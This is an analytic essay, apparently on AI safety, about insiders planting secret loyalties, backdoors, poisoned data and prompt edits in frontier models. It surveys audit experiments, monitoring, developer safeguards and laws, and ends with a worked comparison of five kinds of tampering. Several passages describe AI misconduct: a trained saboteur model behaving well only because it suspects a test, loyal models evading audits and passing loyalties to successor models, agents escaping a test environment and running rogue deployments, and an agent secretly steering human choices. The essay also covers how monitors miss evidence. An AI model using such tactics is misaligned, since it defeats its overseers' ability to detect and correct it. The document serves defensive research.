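Giving a secretly loyal model more ways to help its principal has not made it much easier to detect so far. In an informal follow-up, *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs*, the smallest of the Qwen models learned to help its principal in more varied ways, but prepared tests still detected nothing until the auditor knew who the principal was.

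Sheshadri and colleagues compared black-box and white-box methods on larger models. Their collection, AuditBench, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, and most have learned to deny it. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right, which is generous, since a real auditor would have to check all ten.

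The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat. This rose to 58.0% with the best single addition, a black-box tool in which another model wrote many varied openings of texts for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped much less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit with them, and made results slightly worse on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

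These averages cover all 14 behaviours, most of which aren't loyalties. One comes close to a loyalty, in that the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model when it was able to make the model write users' messages in bulk. In those messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a topic to ask about next.

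Lamerton and Roger had tried a similar method and found nothing without knowing the principal. They wrote a few prompts by hand, while the AuditBench tool produced 20 or 100 different ones at a time. The models and their training also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the number of prompts.

AuditBench also isn't strong evidence that white-box methods don't work on loyalties. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator often had useful evidence but failed to interpret it. For one model, a white-box tool pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have done better with the same tools. However, the AuditBench models had acquired their behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a loyalty spread through much of a model's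 training.

A test on a frontier model had a better result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic. This is roughly the reverse of a loyalty, because the models were trained to harm one particular organization. A researcher who did not know which of five models were saboteurs had two hours to classify them, with help from an automated auditor that had produced about 2,100 conversations. He classified all five correctly.

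On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when averaging scores and summarizing thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A summary could omit evidence of a rare loyalty in the same way.

Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Their result supports the claim that a competent audit would catch a frontier model that openly and frequently works against its developer. It is much weaker evidence that an audit would catch one that waits for a rare opportunity.

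### When a model recognizes a test

Behavioural audits depend on the model acting the same way in tests as in real use. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists models' ability to tell when they are being evaluated as a general problem for such audits. One of the conversations that exposed a saboteur at Anthropic shows how this ability could mislead an auditor.

In the test, someone claiming emergency authority ordered the model to release another AI model outside the company. The saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to damage Anthropic, but that if the situation was a test, refusing might earn trust and more freedom for sabotage later. "The question is: Is this real or a test?" it wrote. It then looked up the supposed authority, found that it did not exist, and refused, which would have looked like good behaviour to someone who read only the refusal.

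This case shows that a version of a frontier model could consider whether it was in a test and what it would gain by behaving well. It doesn't show how often ordinary models reason this way, because this saboteur's training had included documents about a model that sabotages Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues list among the gaps in their work that they did not test a saboteur that reliably recognized evaluations.

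How much a loyal model can hide from an audit depends on how often it recognizes tests. If it recognized nine tests out of ten and behaved well in those, auditors would see only a tenth of its misbehaviour, but could make up for this by running ten times as many tests. If it recognized every test, running more would not help. Nothing in Lamerton and Roger's results suggests that their small models avoided detection this way. The audits failed even without that obstacle, so similar audits of a more capable loyal model could do worse.

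More realistic tests should help, and a developer can model them on records of real work. The developer can also monitor the model in actual use, where there is no staged situation for it to recognize. Kwon and colleagues think good monitoring could limit a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes acts. But an insider might poison the monitor too. Their summary cites research in which 32 fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier.

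White-box methods might detect a loyalty if it leaves traces in a model's internal activity even while the model behaves well. Kwon and colleagues suggest looking for signs that a model gives one person or organization special influence over its actions, compared with similar people or organizations. These signs are hard to separate from ordinary knowledge, since any model will represent a famous president differently from an obscure one. Kwon and colleagues also expect a narrow loyalty to leave a fainter trace if it works more like a backdoor, linking a trigger directly to a response.

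## Can an insider install a lasting hidden loyalty?

The loyal models researchers built in 2026 were small and served one politician in one way. A more ambitious insider would want a frontier model that looked for ways to help its principal in every task it did, hid this from its developer, and stayed loyal through months of further training. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether current methods could produce such a model. Researchers who take the danger seriously disagree about how hard it would be.

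### Three conditions

Dave Banerjee, who wrote *AI Integrity* with Onni Aarne, argued in 2026 that a hidden loyalty could lead to catastrophe only if the model learned the loyalty the attacker intended, could conceal it, and was both capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. He expects this to become a serious risk, probably within a few years.

A model can understand its principal well and still learn something other than what the attacker intended. In Banerjee's example, an attacker wants a model to favour North Korea's leader on a few subjects and gets one that supports authoritarian governments everywhere, which people would soon notice. He doubts that this problem will hinder attackers, since the models in *Phantom Transfer* and in the narrow-loyalty experiment behaved much as their makers intended. Lamerton and Roger's results support him only in part. Their models often failed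 to act on the loyalty in conversations unlike the ones in training, and a broad loyalty would have to work in situations that nobody had foreseen.

An attacker who tries to install a hidden loyalty faces a version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its trainers want. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that if developers can't solve this problem, attackers probably can't either. An attacker might hand power to an apparently loyal model and then find that it was pursuing a different goal. According to the essay, this possibility probably won't deter everyone, since some people might accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of commanding a loyal superintelligence.

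Banerjee is least sure about concealment. A human spy can think in private and leave messages unobserved, but a developer can read a model's written reasoning and deny it private notes and unmonitored contact with other agents. The training that installs the loyalty may also reveal it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject biases its internal activity so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject.

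*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a more recent report from Apollo Research, is less comforting. It states that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish production models from Hacker-Opus, a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Hacker-Opus was built to seek reward, not to serve a principal, but auditors looking for a hidden loyalty would rely on many of the same tests.

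Banerjee names three abilities that might each be enough to meet the last condition: automating AI research, persuading people far better than humans can, and controlling robots or other physical systems. He expects automated research to come first. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to scheme for an attacker. But METR, which evaluates frontier models, found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents working inside the companies could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing, and might have had a reason to. Doing so is much easier than serving a principal undetected for months, but the finding makes it harder to argue that today's agents couldn't scheme at all.

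### Lasting through later training

If an insider adds a hidden loyalty nine months into a year of training, the remaining three months could gradually erase it even if nobody suspects it, because the developer is still changing the weights for other reasons. Banerjee concludes that the attacker would also have to train the model to resist changes to its loyalty, including by pretending to have lost it. Auditors can test for this resistance as well as for the loyalty itself.

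The experiments on backdoors don't show how likely a loyalty is to survive. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, and those planted by Hu and colleagues survived all of post-training, but training models to talk like pirates removed several others. All of these backdoors had fixed triggers, and later training that never includes the trigger does little to remove the response. A broad loyalty affects many kinds of conversation, so later training is more likely to elicit and penalize it. But if the model conceals the loyalty throughout training, there is no bad behavior to penalize, so the loyalty is more likely to last.

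An insider could add the loyalty at the very end of training so that no later training erases it, but Banerjee points out that frontier models have no such end point, because companies release them in stages and keep updating them. An update might weaken the loyalty or start from an older checkpoint without it, and the insider would then have to add it again. If each attempt carried a 10% risk of discovery, five attempts would carry a risk of about 41%.

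### How much data a broad loyalty needs

Repeated attempts are riskier still if each one takes a lot of data. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon (2026) expects a broad loyalty to need far more data than a fixed trigger, because the model has to pursue a goal in situations the attacker never described rather than just link a pattern to a response. Lamerton and Roger's experiment fits this view, since even their narrow loyalty took far more examples than a simple backdoor.

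One commenter on Kwon's essay strongly disagreed. The commenter argued that a frontier model's training data already covers what a well-known principal wants, so a single prompt could make the model play a secret sympathizer of the Chinese Communist Party. That data also includes the work of countless advertisers and propagandists with hidden agendas. The commenter expected a fairly small amount of training to be enough to connect a cue to behaviour the model could already produce.

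Kwon conceded that nobody needs to teach the model these facts, but still thought it would be hard to give it a lasting disposition to act on them. Playing a part when asked is different from planning on someone's behalf during unrelated work. Neither of them had run the experiment that would settle the matter. Lamerton and Roger's models were also far weaker than late-2026 models, which might learn the same loyalty from fewer examples.

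If Kwon is right, developers have a better chance of finding the data behind a broad loyalty than the 250 documents behind a simple backdoor. He thinks this defence could fail if harmless-looking data of the kind used in *Phantom Transfer* can teach goals as well as preferences, or if an insider needs no extra data. For example, some developers use AI graders that apply a written set of principles, often called a constitution, and changing one principle could influence every answer the graders score. But a constitution is short enough for many employees to read.

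### Passing the loyalty to the next model

A new model pre-trained from scratch starts with fresh weights, so it doesn't inherit the old model's loyalty. But if the old model helps to build the new one, it could put the loyalty back. In a January 2026 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson describes this happening when AI has almost fully automated AI research. In his scenario, the attacker has to succeed only once, because the loyal model passes its loyalty on to new models until every advanced system at the company serves the same principal.

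For this to happen, several things would have to be true:

- The loyal model works on something that shapes its successor's behaviour, such as the training data, the graders or the code.
- It manages to train in the loyalty, which means solving the same problems as a human attacker.
- Reviewers and monitoring software miss the change.
- The loyalty survives the rest of the successor's training, and the successor passes it on again.

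The chance of failure at each step compounds over several generations. If each model had an 80% chance of passing on its loyalty, the loyalty would have about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of surviving five handovers. At 95% per handover, it would have a 77% chance. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real chance, which could rise as models become more capable.

Kwon thinks defenders have an opportunity when a loyal model tries to pass its loyalty to its successor. A loyal model could help its principal in many ways, but it can pass on its loyalty only by affecting how the developer builds the next model. The developer can therefore concentrate its checks on changes to training data, code, weights and constitutions. This works only if the models doing the checking are not also loyal to the attacker.

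AI already does much of the work in which such tampering could occur. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure had been below 1% in February, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time.

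People see very little of this work directly. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring models flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. They estimate that the company's most-used internal platform has 50 to 100 million transcripts in total, so people read at most about one in a million. They found no published test of how well these human reviewers catch problems.

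People still set the overall direction and decide whether to start large training runs or release models, but their judgement may be less independent than it looks. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour, though some would presumably have chosen it anyway.

AI also seems to be speeding up research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

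Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. It is met when overall progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. These measurements show that a model with a hidden loyalty would have many opportunities to try to train that loyalty into its successor, but they don't test whether it could succeed.

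### What the developer records and checks

Davidson's note compares three levels of protection, which he calls plans A, B and C.

| | Reliably prevents someone from swapping the deployed model or its prompt | Audits the finished model | Keeps tamper-proof records of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No |

Davidson suspected that frontier companies were at plan C, under which an insider could swap the audited model for a different one. Under plan B, people use the model that was audited, but auditors have to look for a hidden loyalty without access to the training data. He expects this to be too weak in the long run. Under plan A, auditors can also search the training data, and return to it if the model later behaves oddly.

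Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have reached plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because very capable AI could help them build the record-keeping systems. But a secretly loyal model could leave gaps in the systems it helped build, so a company would be safer setting them up early. Davidson also thought in January that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models that existed then. In May, Lamerton and Roger's prepared tests failed to find the loyalty in their own model unless the auditor knew the principal's name.

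### Planted loyalties and accidental goals

Developers already worry about misaligned goals that arise by accident in training. Banerjee argues that planted loyalties are easier to defend against, and gives five reasons.

A developer may be able to copy the attack by training a loyalty into a test model with the same method, studying the traces this leaves and looking for them in its real models. This wouldn't work for an accidental goal, which comes with no method to copy. Minder and colleagues' results suggest that some kinds of training leave usable traces, but Banerjee presents this defence as a possibility, not a likelihood. However, a deliberate attacker can learn which audits a company uses and keep adjusting the model until it passes them. Davidson suggests limiting who knows the details of the audits, as with data filters.

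Banerjee also expects attackers to need help from automated AI researchers, because the work will be too hard for one person. The attackers would have to tell the AI what they wanted, so a developer could monitor employees' requests, which is easier than following the work of superhuman models. This works only if the attacker uses the company's own AI. Someone who prepared poisoned data on outside computers would leave no such request in the company's logs. Plan A would at least record the data when it arrived, but plans B and C might not record it at all.

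Similar training methods could make different companies' models misaligned in similar ways, but the models are unlikely to share a planted loyalty. A government could therefore look for one by giving several companies' models the same task and investigating where they disagree. Banerjee admits this fails if one attacker gets into every company, or if one company moves so far ahead that no other model can check its work. He thinks such a lead is more likely than not. The comparison is also harder to use inside a developer, because the developer would be reluctant to show its training code to a rival's model.

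Catching an attacker can end the threat from that person. The company can dismiss the employee, support a prosecution and retrain the model with more confidence than if the cause were a faulty training method, which may produce another misaligned model. This applies best to an employee acting alone, since a state can recruit someone else. It also assumes that investigators can prove who was responsible, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* warns that a deliberate loyalty could be passed off as accidental. The records kept under plan A could help investigators trace a loyalty to its source. Under plan B, a company might find the loyalty and never learn where it came from.

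Finally, there are few enough plausible principals to list. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, such as leaders of powerful states and AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if he includes all the insiders with access to training systems. Nobody can list every possible accidental goal. Kwon makes the same argument but points out that checking each name takes a lot of work, because evaluators have to try many situations and distinguish loyalty from ordinary favouritism.

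The tests would be practical to run. Checking 2,000 names in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 2 million conversations, far fewer than Anthropic's agents produce in a week. The results would be harder to interpret. If the tests wrongly implicated 5% of the names, the company would have about 100 false suspects. The tests could also miss a loyalty that needed a password, even if the right name was on the list.

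A model that takes instructions from its principal needs some way to recognize that person, so auditors can try to impersonate the principal and see how the model responds. A model with an accidental goal may not have this weakness. A loyal model is also less likely to want something as extreme as human extinction, since its principal presumably wants to stay alive. But it has an ally with money, authority or legal protection, which a model with an accidental goal may lack. An ally inside the company could weaken the checks that Banerjee's argument relies on, and he is not confident that companies have those checks now.

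### When the attacker approves the changes

The most powerful ally would be an executive. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. A chief executive may have the authority to approve training data that an engineer would have to add secretly, against the rules. The change would then not be unauthorized in the ordinary sense.

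*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secret loyalty by whether operators, auditors and users know about it, not by whether someone at the company approved it. A model therefore has a hidden loyalty if a chief executive orders it to defend the company and hides the order from the board and the public. If the executive gave the same order openly, it would be a policy that people could criticize.

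Hidden loyalties will sometimes be hard to distinguish from company policy. Banerjee and Aarne point out that news networks and social media companies already enforce editorial policies, which can blur into loyalty to the owner. A model that treats its developer leniently may be following an unpublished policy. Clear public rules would make it easier to recognize behaviour that departs from them.

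Requiring a second person's approval gives little protection if an executive can replace that person. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" rules for access to training systems, under which even executives must prove they are authorized to make a change. Davidson and colleagues propose spreading decision-making authority so that no leader controls the whole process.

Outside evaluators could also help. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams'. Their independence would depend partly on who controls what they examine and publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of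 the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers, but an executive could give the same reason to conceal tampering.

AI agents could also remove one of the remaining checks on an executive, the need for staff willing to carry out orders.

### AI agents with staff access

An AI agent with an employee's access could act for a human insider, or tamper with a model because of its own misaligned goals. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* observes that most existing insider-risk rules refer to people. Many of their safeguards don't transfer well to agents, which don't show warning signs such as a dismissal or money trouble and have no career to lose if they are caught.

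In other ways, agents are easier to control than people. A company can record everything an agent does, repeat its task under test conditions and withdraw access from all its copies at once. But the company has to act quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent with access to training data could add 250 documents in much less time.

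## The five kinds compared at a frontier developer in late 2026

How quickly a developer could stop an agent or a person from adding bad data depends on what the developer records and who checks the records. Companies publish some of this information, partly to satisfy new laws.

### What developers say they record and check

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has a short entry on insider threats. The company screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors internal activity for anything unusual. It protects model weights with encryption, constant monitoring and access controls, such as detailed logs and approval by more than one person.

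These measures mostly concern access to the weights. OpenAI also counts training data among the assets it protects from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise", but it doesn't mention system prompts or describe any record of changes to datasets. It calls its list of measures non-exhaustive, so it may well have controls for both.

A fuller account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, followed in November and covers the company's safeguards from training to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains how they work. OpenAI monitors its frontier models throughout research and all internal use that involves tools. A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop is applied in the systems that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

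OpenAI tightened these safeguards because its models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, not because of disloyal staff. The monitoring could still expose some insiders, because anyone who tells an agent to alter a dataset leaves a record of the request and of the agent's work, though altering the dataset by hand leaves no such record. OpenAI also generally requires staff who use Codex, its coding agent, to use Auto-Review, which looks for risky actions but refers them back to the user, so it is little help if the user is the insider.

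Anthropic addresses insiders more directly in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. By 1 January 2027 it aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI systems to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. One stated purpose is to make sure nobody has manipulated the training. This was still a goal in October 2026, and the company describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

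Anthropic has made more progress against model swaps. Its *Previous goals* explains the concern that sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve them. By October the company had a prototype, running on its production systems, that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. The company had also started signing all tokens passed between its internal systems, which exposed one harmless, extremely rare fault. Like hashes of the weights, these checks would not reveal an edited system prompt or a model trained on poisoned data.

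Anthropic also used to review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's published constitution. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely, and a later rerun also found nothing. These results are mildly reassuring about crude tampering. But the review looked for problems that Claude could detect, and the harmless-looking examples in *Phantom Transfer* escaped detection by language models that had been told about the attack.

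Anthropic removes some details from the public roadmap to avoid telling attackers about its protections, but all full-time employees get the complete version. This helps staff hold the company to its goals, but it also gives an employee who might tamper with the systems information that outsiders lack.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, developers should show that "even malicious employees" with the highest level of access could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. Developers should consider unauthorized changes to models and apply their controls to everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone. Its own plan for that stage includes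 the central records but does not promise to restrain its chief executive.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including Google DeepMind and xAI. In 2024, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone build biological weapons. These thresholds don't cover whether anyone has tampered with the model. The security sections of the two companies' 2025 frameworks dealt mainly with theft of the weights. xAI's most relevant commitments on tampering are still the ones it made after the May 2025 edit to Grok.

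### What outsiders have checked

Most of these safeguards are known only from the companies' own descriptions. OpenAI does have outside security audits, including a SOC 2 Type II audit, which tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Such an audit can support a claim about access controls, but it does not check a model for backdoors.

OpenAI's handling of alerts shows how practice can differ from policy. After the Hugging Face incident, the company introduced a rule that staff must pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Yet in September the company took two and a half hours to stop an agent whose behaviour a person was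 already reviewing. Either staff did not treat the alert as high priority, or they missed the limit by about two hours. The Control Room can now carry out a stop order in seconds, but someone still has to give it.

Staff warnings don't always lead to action either. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, describes emails sent months before the models escaped, in which two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the company could release the models on time.

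Independent scrutiny has increased since then. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own investigations of the July incident. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would give evaluators specific claims to check, though OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

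None of this directly tests whether a company would catch an employee who tampered with a model. Banerjee and Aarne propose testing this with exercises, organized by the US government, in which intelligence agencies' teams attack developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison frontier models. No developer seems to have published the results of an exercise like this.

### What the law requires

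California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must include how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Anthropic announced its framework in December 2025, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves the same purpose.

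The quoted words clearly apply to an employee who damages or replaces the weights of an unreleased model, but they don't obviously apply to one who edits a system prompt. Poisoned data is a harder case because the employee changes only the data, and the company's authorized training then changes the weights.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Unauthorized modification of weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape control can also count, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A hidden loyalty might therefore qualify, but these rules would not have required xAI to report either of its unauthorized prompt edits.

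The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, calls for planning against insider threats. Its security commitment refers to "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". That wording fits stolen weights better than a dataset altered by someone with permission to edit it.

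New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It is similar to California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, proposes that governments also require developers to secure the systems they control.

Employees who tamper with models may face criminal charges. Banerjee and Aarne think the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. The law is less settled when no foreign government is involved.

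### Five acts on one day

This section compares the five kinds of tampering at an invented developer with 4,000 employees and 300 million weekly users, who start 6 billion conversations a week. The developer releases an updated model every eight weeks, with the next due in four. It is also pre-training a new model on 100,000 processors, which will take another 60 days. It reviews code, compares its prompts with approved copies every hour and tests models before release. It can prevent model swaps but has no tamper-proof record of its training data, which puts it at plan B in Davidson's scheme.

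One Monday, an employee commits all five acts. Few real employees would have enough access to do this.

**Sabotage.** The employee changes the training software so that it wastes 5% of the computing power without causing errors. Only the engineers are likely to notice, and they might do so within days if they have a good forecast of how fast the training run should go, or not at all if they don't. Over 60 days, at $2 per processor-hour, the change would waste about $14 million and delay the new model by roughly three days. The weights are undamaged, so the engineers only need to correct the software, and no users are exposed. The company may never learn whether the change was deliberate.

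If the employee had crashed the run instead, engineers would have noticed within minutes. But they would have had little reason to suspect a colleague, because a run this size would break down about every half hour anyway.

**Inserted data.** The employee adds a few hundred examples to the fine-tuning data for the next release. These examples teach the model to write a security flaw into software when a rare trigger appears. If no reviewer notices them, the flaw reaches users in four weeks. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains the trigger. Testers who send 10,000 ordinary requests before the release have about a 10% chance of encountering it, while users will encounter it 60,000 times a week.

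The first person to notice might be a customer's security engineer who keeps finding the same flaw. If this takes 16 weeks, the trigger will have appeared in 960,000 conversations. The company must then remove everything the employee added and repeat the post-training from an earlier checkpoint. It must do the same for a later release trained on the same data, and check any models that learned from either one. Customers have to repair the software themselves. Without good records, the company can't be sure it has found all the employee's data.

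**Planted code.** The employee hides a flaw in the program that controls who can edit datasets. A second person, or a reviewing model, might catch it within hours. If they miss it, the flaw could remain for weeks or years. The XZ backdoor lasted for weeks, and the security alert that a state IT manager disabled stayed off for years.

Engineers can reverse the change in minutes once they find it. They then have to check everything anyone could have done through the opening, including altering the logs they would use for this check. The flaw harms no users until somebody exploits it.

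**Prompt edit.** The employee adds a political instruction to the system prompt. The hourly comparison should catch this, but the edited prompt could reach nearly 36 million new conversations first. Without the comparison, discovery would depend on how obvious the instruction was. Users might notice an obvious one within hours, as they did with Grok in May 2025, but in six hours it could reach more than 200 million conversations. An instruction that affected only 0.03% of conversations, the share Anthropic expected its hidden restriction on Fable 5 to affect, would change about 1.8 million a week and might go unnoticed for months.

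Restoring the old prompt takes minutes. The company can't take back answers that people have already read or acted on, and may not know which answers the instruction changed.

**Hidden loyalty.** The employee also adds 60,000 conversations, about as many as Lamerton and Roger needed for their small models, to make the next model secretly loyal to a politician. They would make up about 6% of a fine-tuning set the size of OLMo 2 1B's, so a reviewer who read 100 random examples would see about six on average. Such a review is probably the company's best chance to catch the loyalty, provided the examples look suspicious.

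After training, the company must rely on its tests of the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the kinds a frontier developer might use: fixed sets of test questions, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each has limits. Because prepared tests did poorly in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, there is no good basis for estimating how long it would take to discover the tampering.

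Anyone the politician wanted to harm would be exposed, even if they never used the model. The company would have to retrain the model, check every other model it had helped to build, and work out what it had done for the politician. Even then, the company could not be sure the loyalty was gone, because it might appear only in situations nobody had thought to test.

In this example, the company would probably discover the prompt edit first, which could expose the other four acts. If it traced the edit to the employee's account and examined everything else the account had changed that day, it might find all five within a few days. If it accepted that the edit was a well-meant mistake, as xAI did with its February 2025 edit, it might not investigate further. Companies can't count on finding a hidden loyalty this way, because someone trying to install one has no reason to do anything conspicuous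 as well.

### The comparison

The table applies the three yardsticks more generally. It lists forms of the same kind separately when their ratings differ, and shows whether each rating is based mainly on a real incident, an experiment or reasoning.

| Kind and form | How easy to detect | How easy to reverse | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud sabotage | Easy to see, but engineers may blame a fault for months (incident) | Easy if clean copies survive; sometimes impossible if they don't (incident) | Lost time and money (incident) |
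| Quiet sabotage | Hard: it looks like bad luck or a bug (reasoning) | Easy for wasted computing power; harder for damaged weights (reasoning) | A late or weaker model (reasoning) |
| Inserted data, openly harmful | Moderate: reading samples can reveal it (experiment) | Moderate: clean training often fails to remove it, so the developer may have to go back to a clean checkpoint (experiment) | Can make an agent run an attacker's program (experiment) |
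| Inserted data, harmless-looking | Hard: most filters miss nearly all of it (experiment) | Hard without records of where it came from (experiment) | Mostly changed preferences so far (experiment) |
| Planted code in ordinary software | Moderate: days to years (incident) | Easy for the code, hard for what someone did with it (incident) | From none to access to every other system (reasoning) |
| Planted code in training software or compilers | Hard for anyone testing the model, easier for a code reviewer (experiment) | Moderate: may require new code, retraining or both (experiment) | A backdoor in every model the code trains or converts (experiment) |
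| Loud prompt edit | Easy: hours or days (incident) | Easy (incident) | Brief, but can reach every user (incident) |
| Quiet prompt edit | Hard for users, easy for a developer that compares the text (reasoning) | Easy (reasoning) | Distorted answers for as long as it lasts (reasoning) |
| Narrow hidden loyalty | Hard unless auditors know the principal (experiment) | Moderate to hard: nobody can test every situation (reasoning) | Serious harm in a few conversations (experiment) |
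| Broad hidden loyalty | Probably very hard (reasoning) | Very hard if the model has helped build others (reasoning) | Potentially the worst of all (reasoning) |

Real incidents support only eight of the 30 ratings. Six of those concern loud sabotage and loud prompt edits, since people can only report incidents they notice. Nearly all the ratings for the quietest forms come from experiments or reasoning, and those for broad loyalties come from reasoning alone.

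A developer can improve some of these ratings. For example, complete records of training data would make it easier to reverse both kinds of inserted data and any loyalties that come from them. It is less clear how a developer could confirm that a broad loyalty was gone.

### Is the hardest tampering to detect also the worst?

Tampering that is harder to detect is not always harder to reverse or more harmful. Broad loyalties seem to rank high on all three measures and easily noticed prompt edits rank low, but several other rows don't follow this pattern.

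Quiet prompt edits can be very hard for users to detect, but they are the easiest kind of tampering to reverse. Quiet sabotage may never be discovered, yet in the example the company lost three days and no users were harmed. Loud sabotage can be obvious and irreversible, as it was for the defence manufacturer that lost its main production software and the only backup tapes.

An obvious prompt edit could also do lasting harm if the model can take actions as well as write text. An instruction that made agents send money or delete files might last only ten minutes, but restoring the prompt would not bring the money or files back. The Grok edits provide no evidence about this risk, because they changed only what the chatbot wrote.

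The rule also treats all hard-to-detect tampering alike. Some tampering is hard to detect because it rarely does anything, and some because each harmful act looks innocent. If *p* is the chance that any one harmful answer leads someone to discover the tampering, and this chance stays the same, then on average:

harmful answers up to discovery = 1 ÷ *p*

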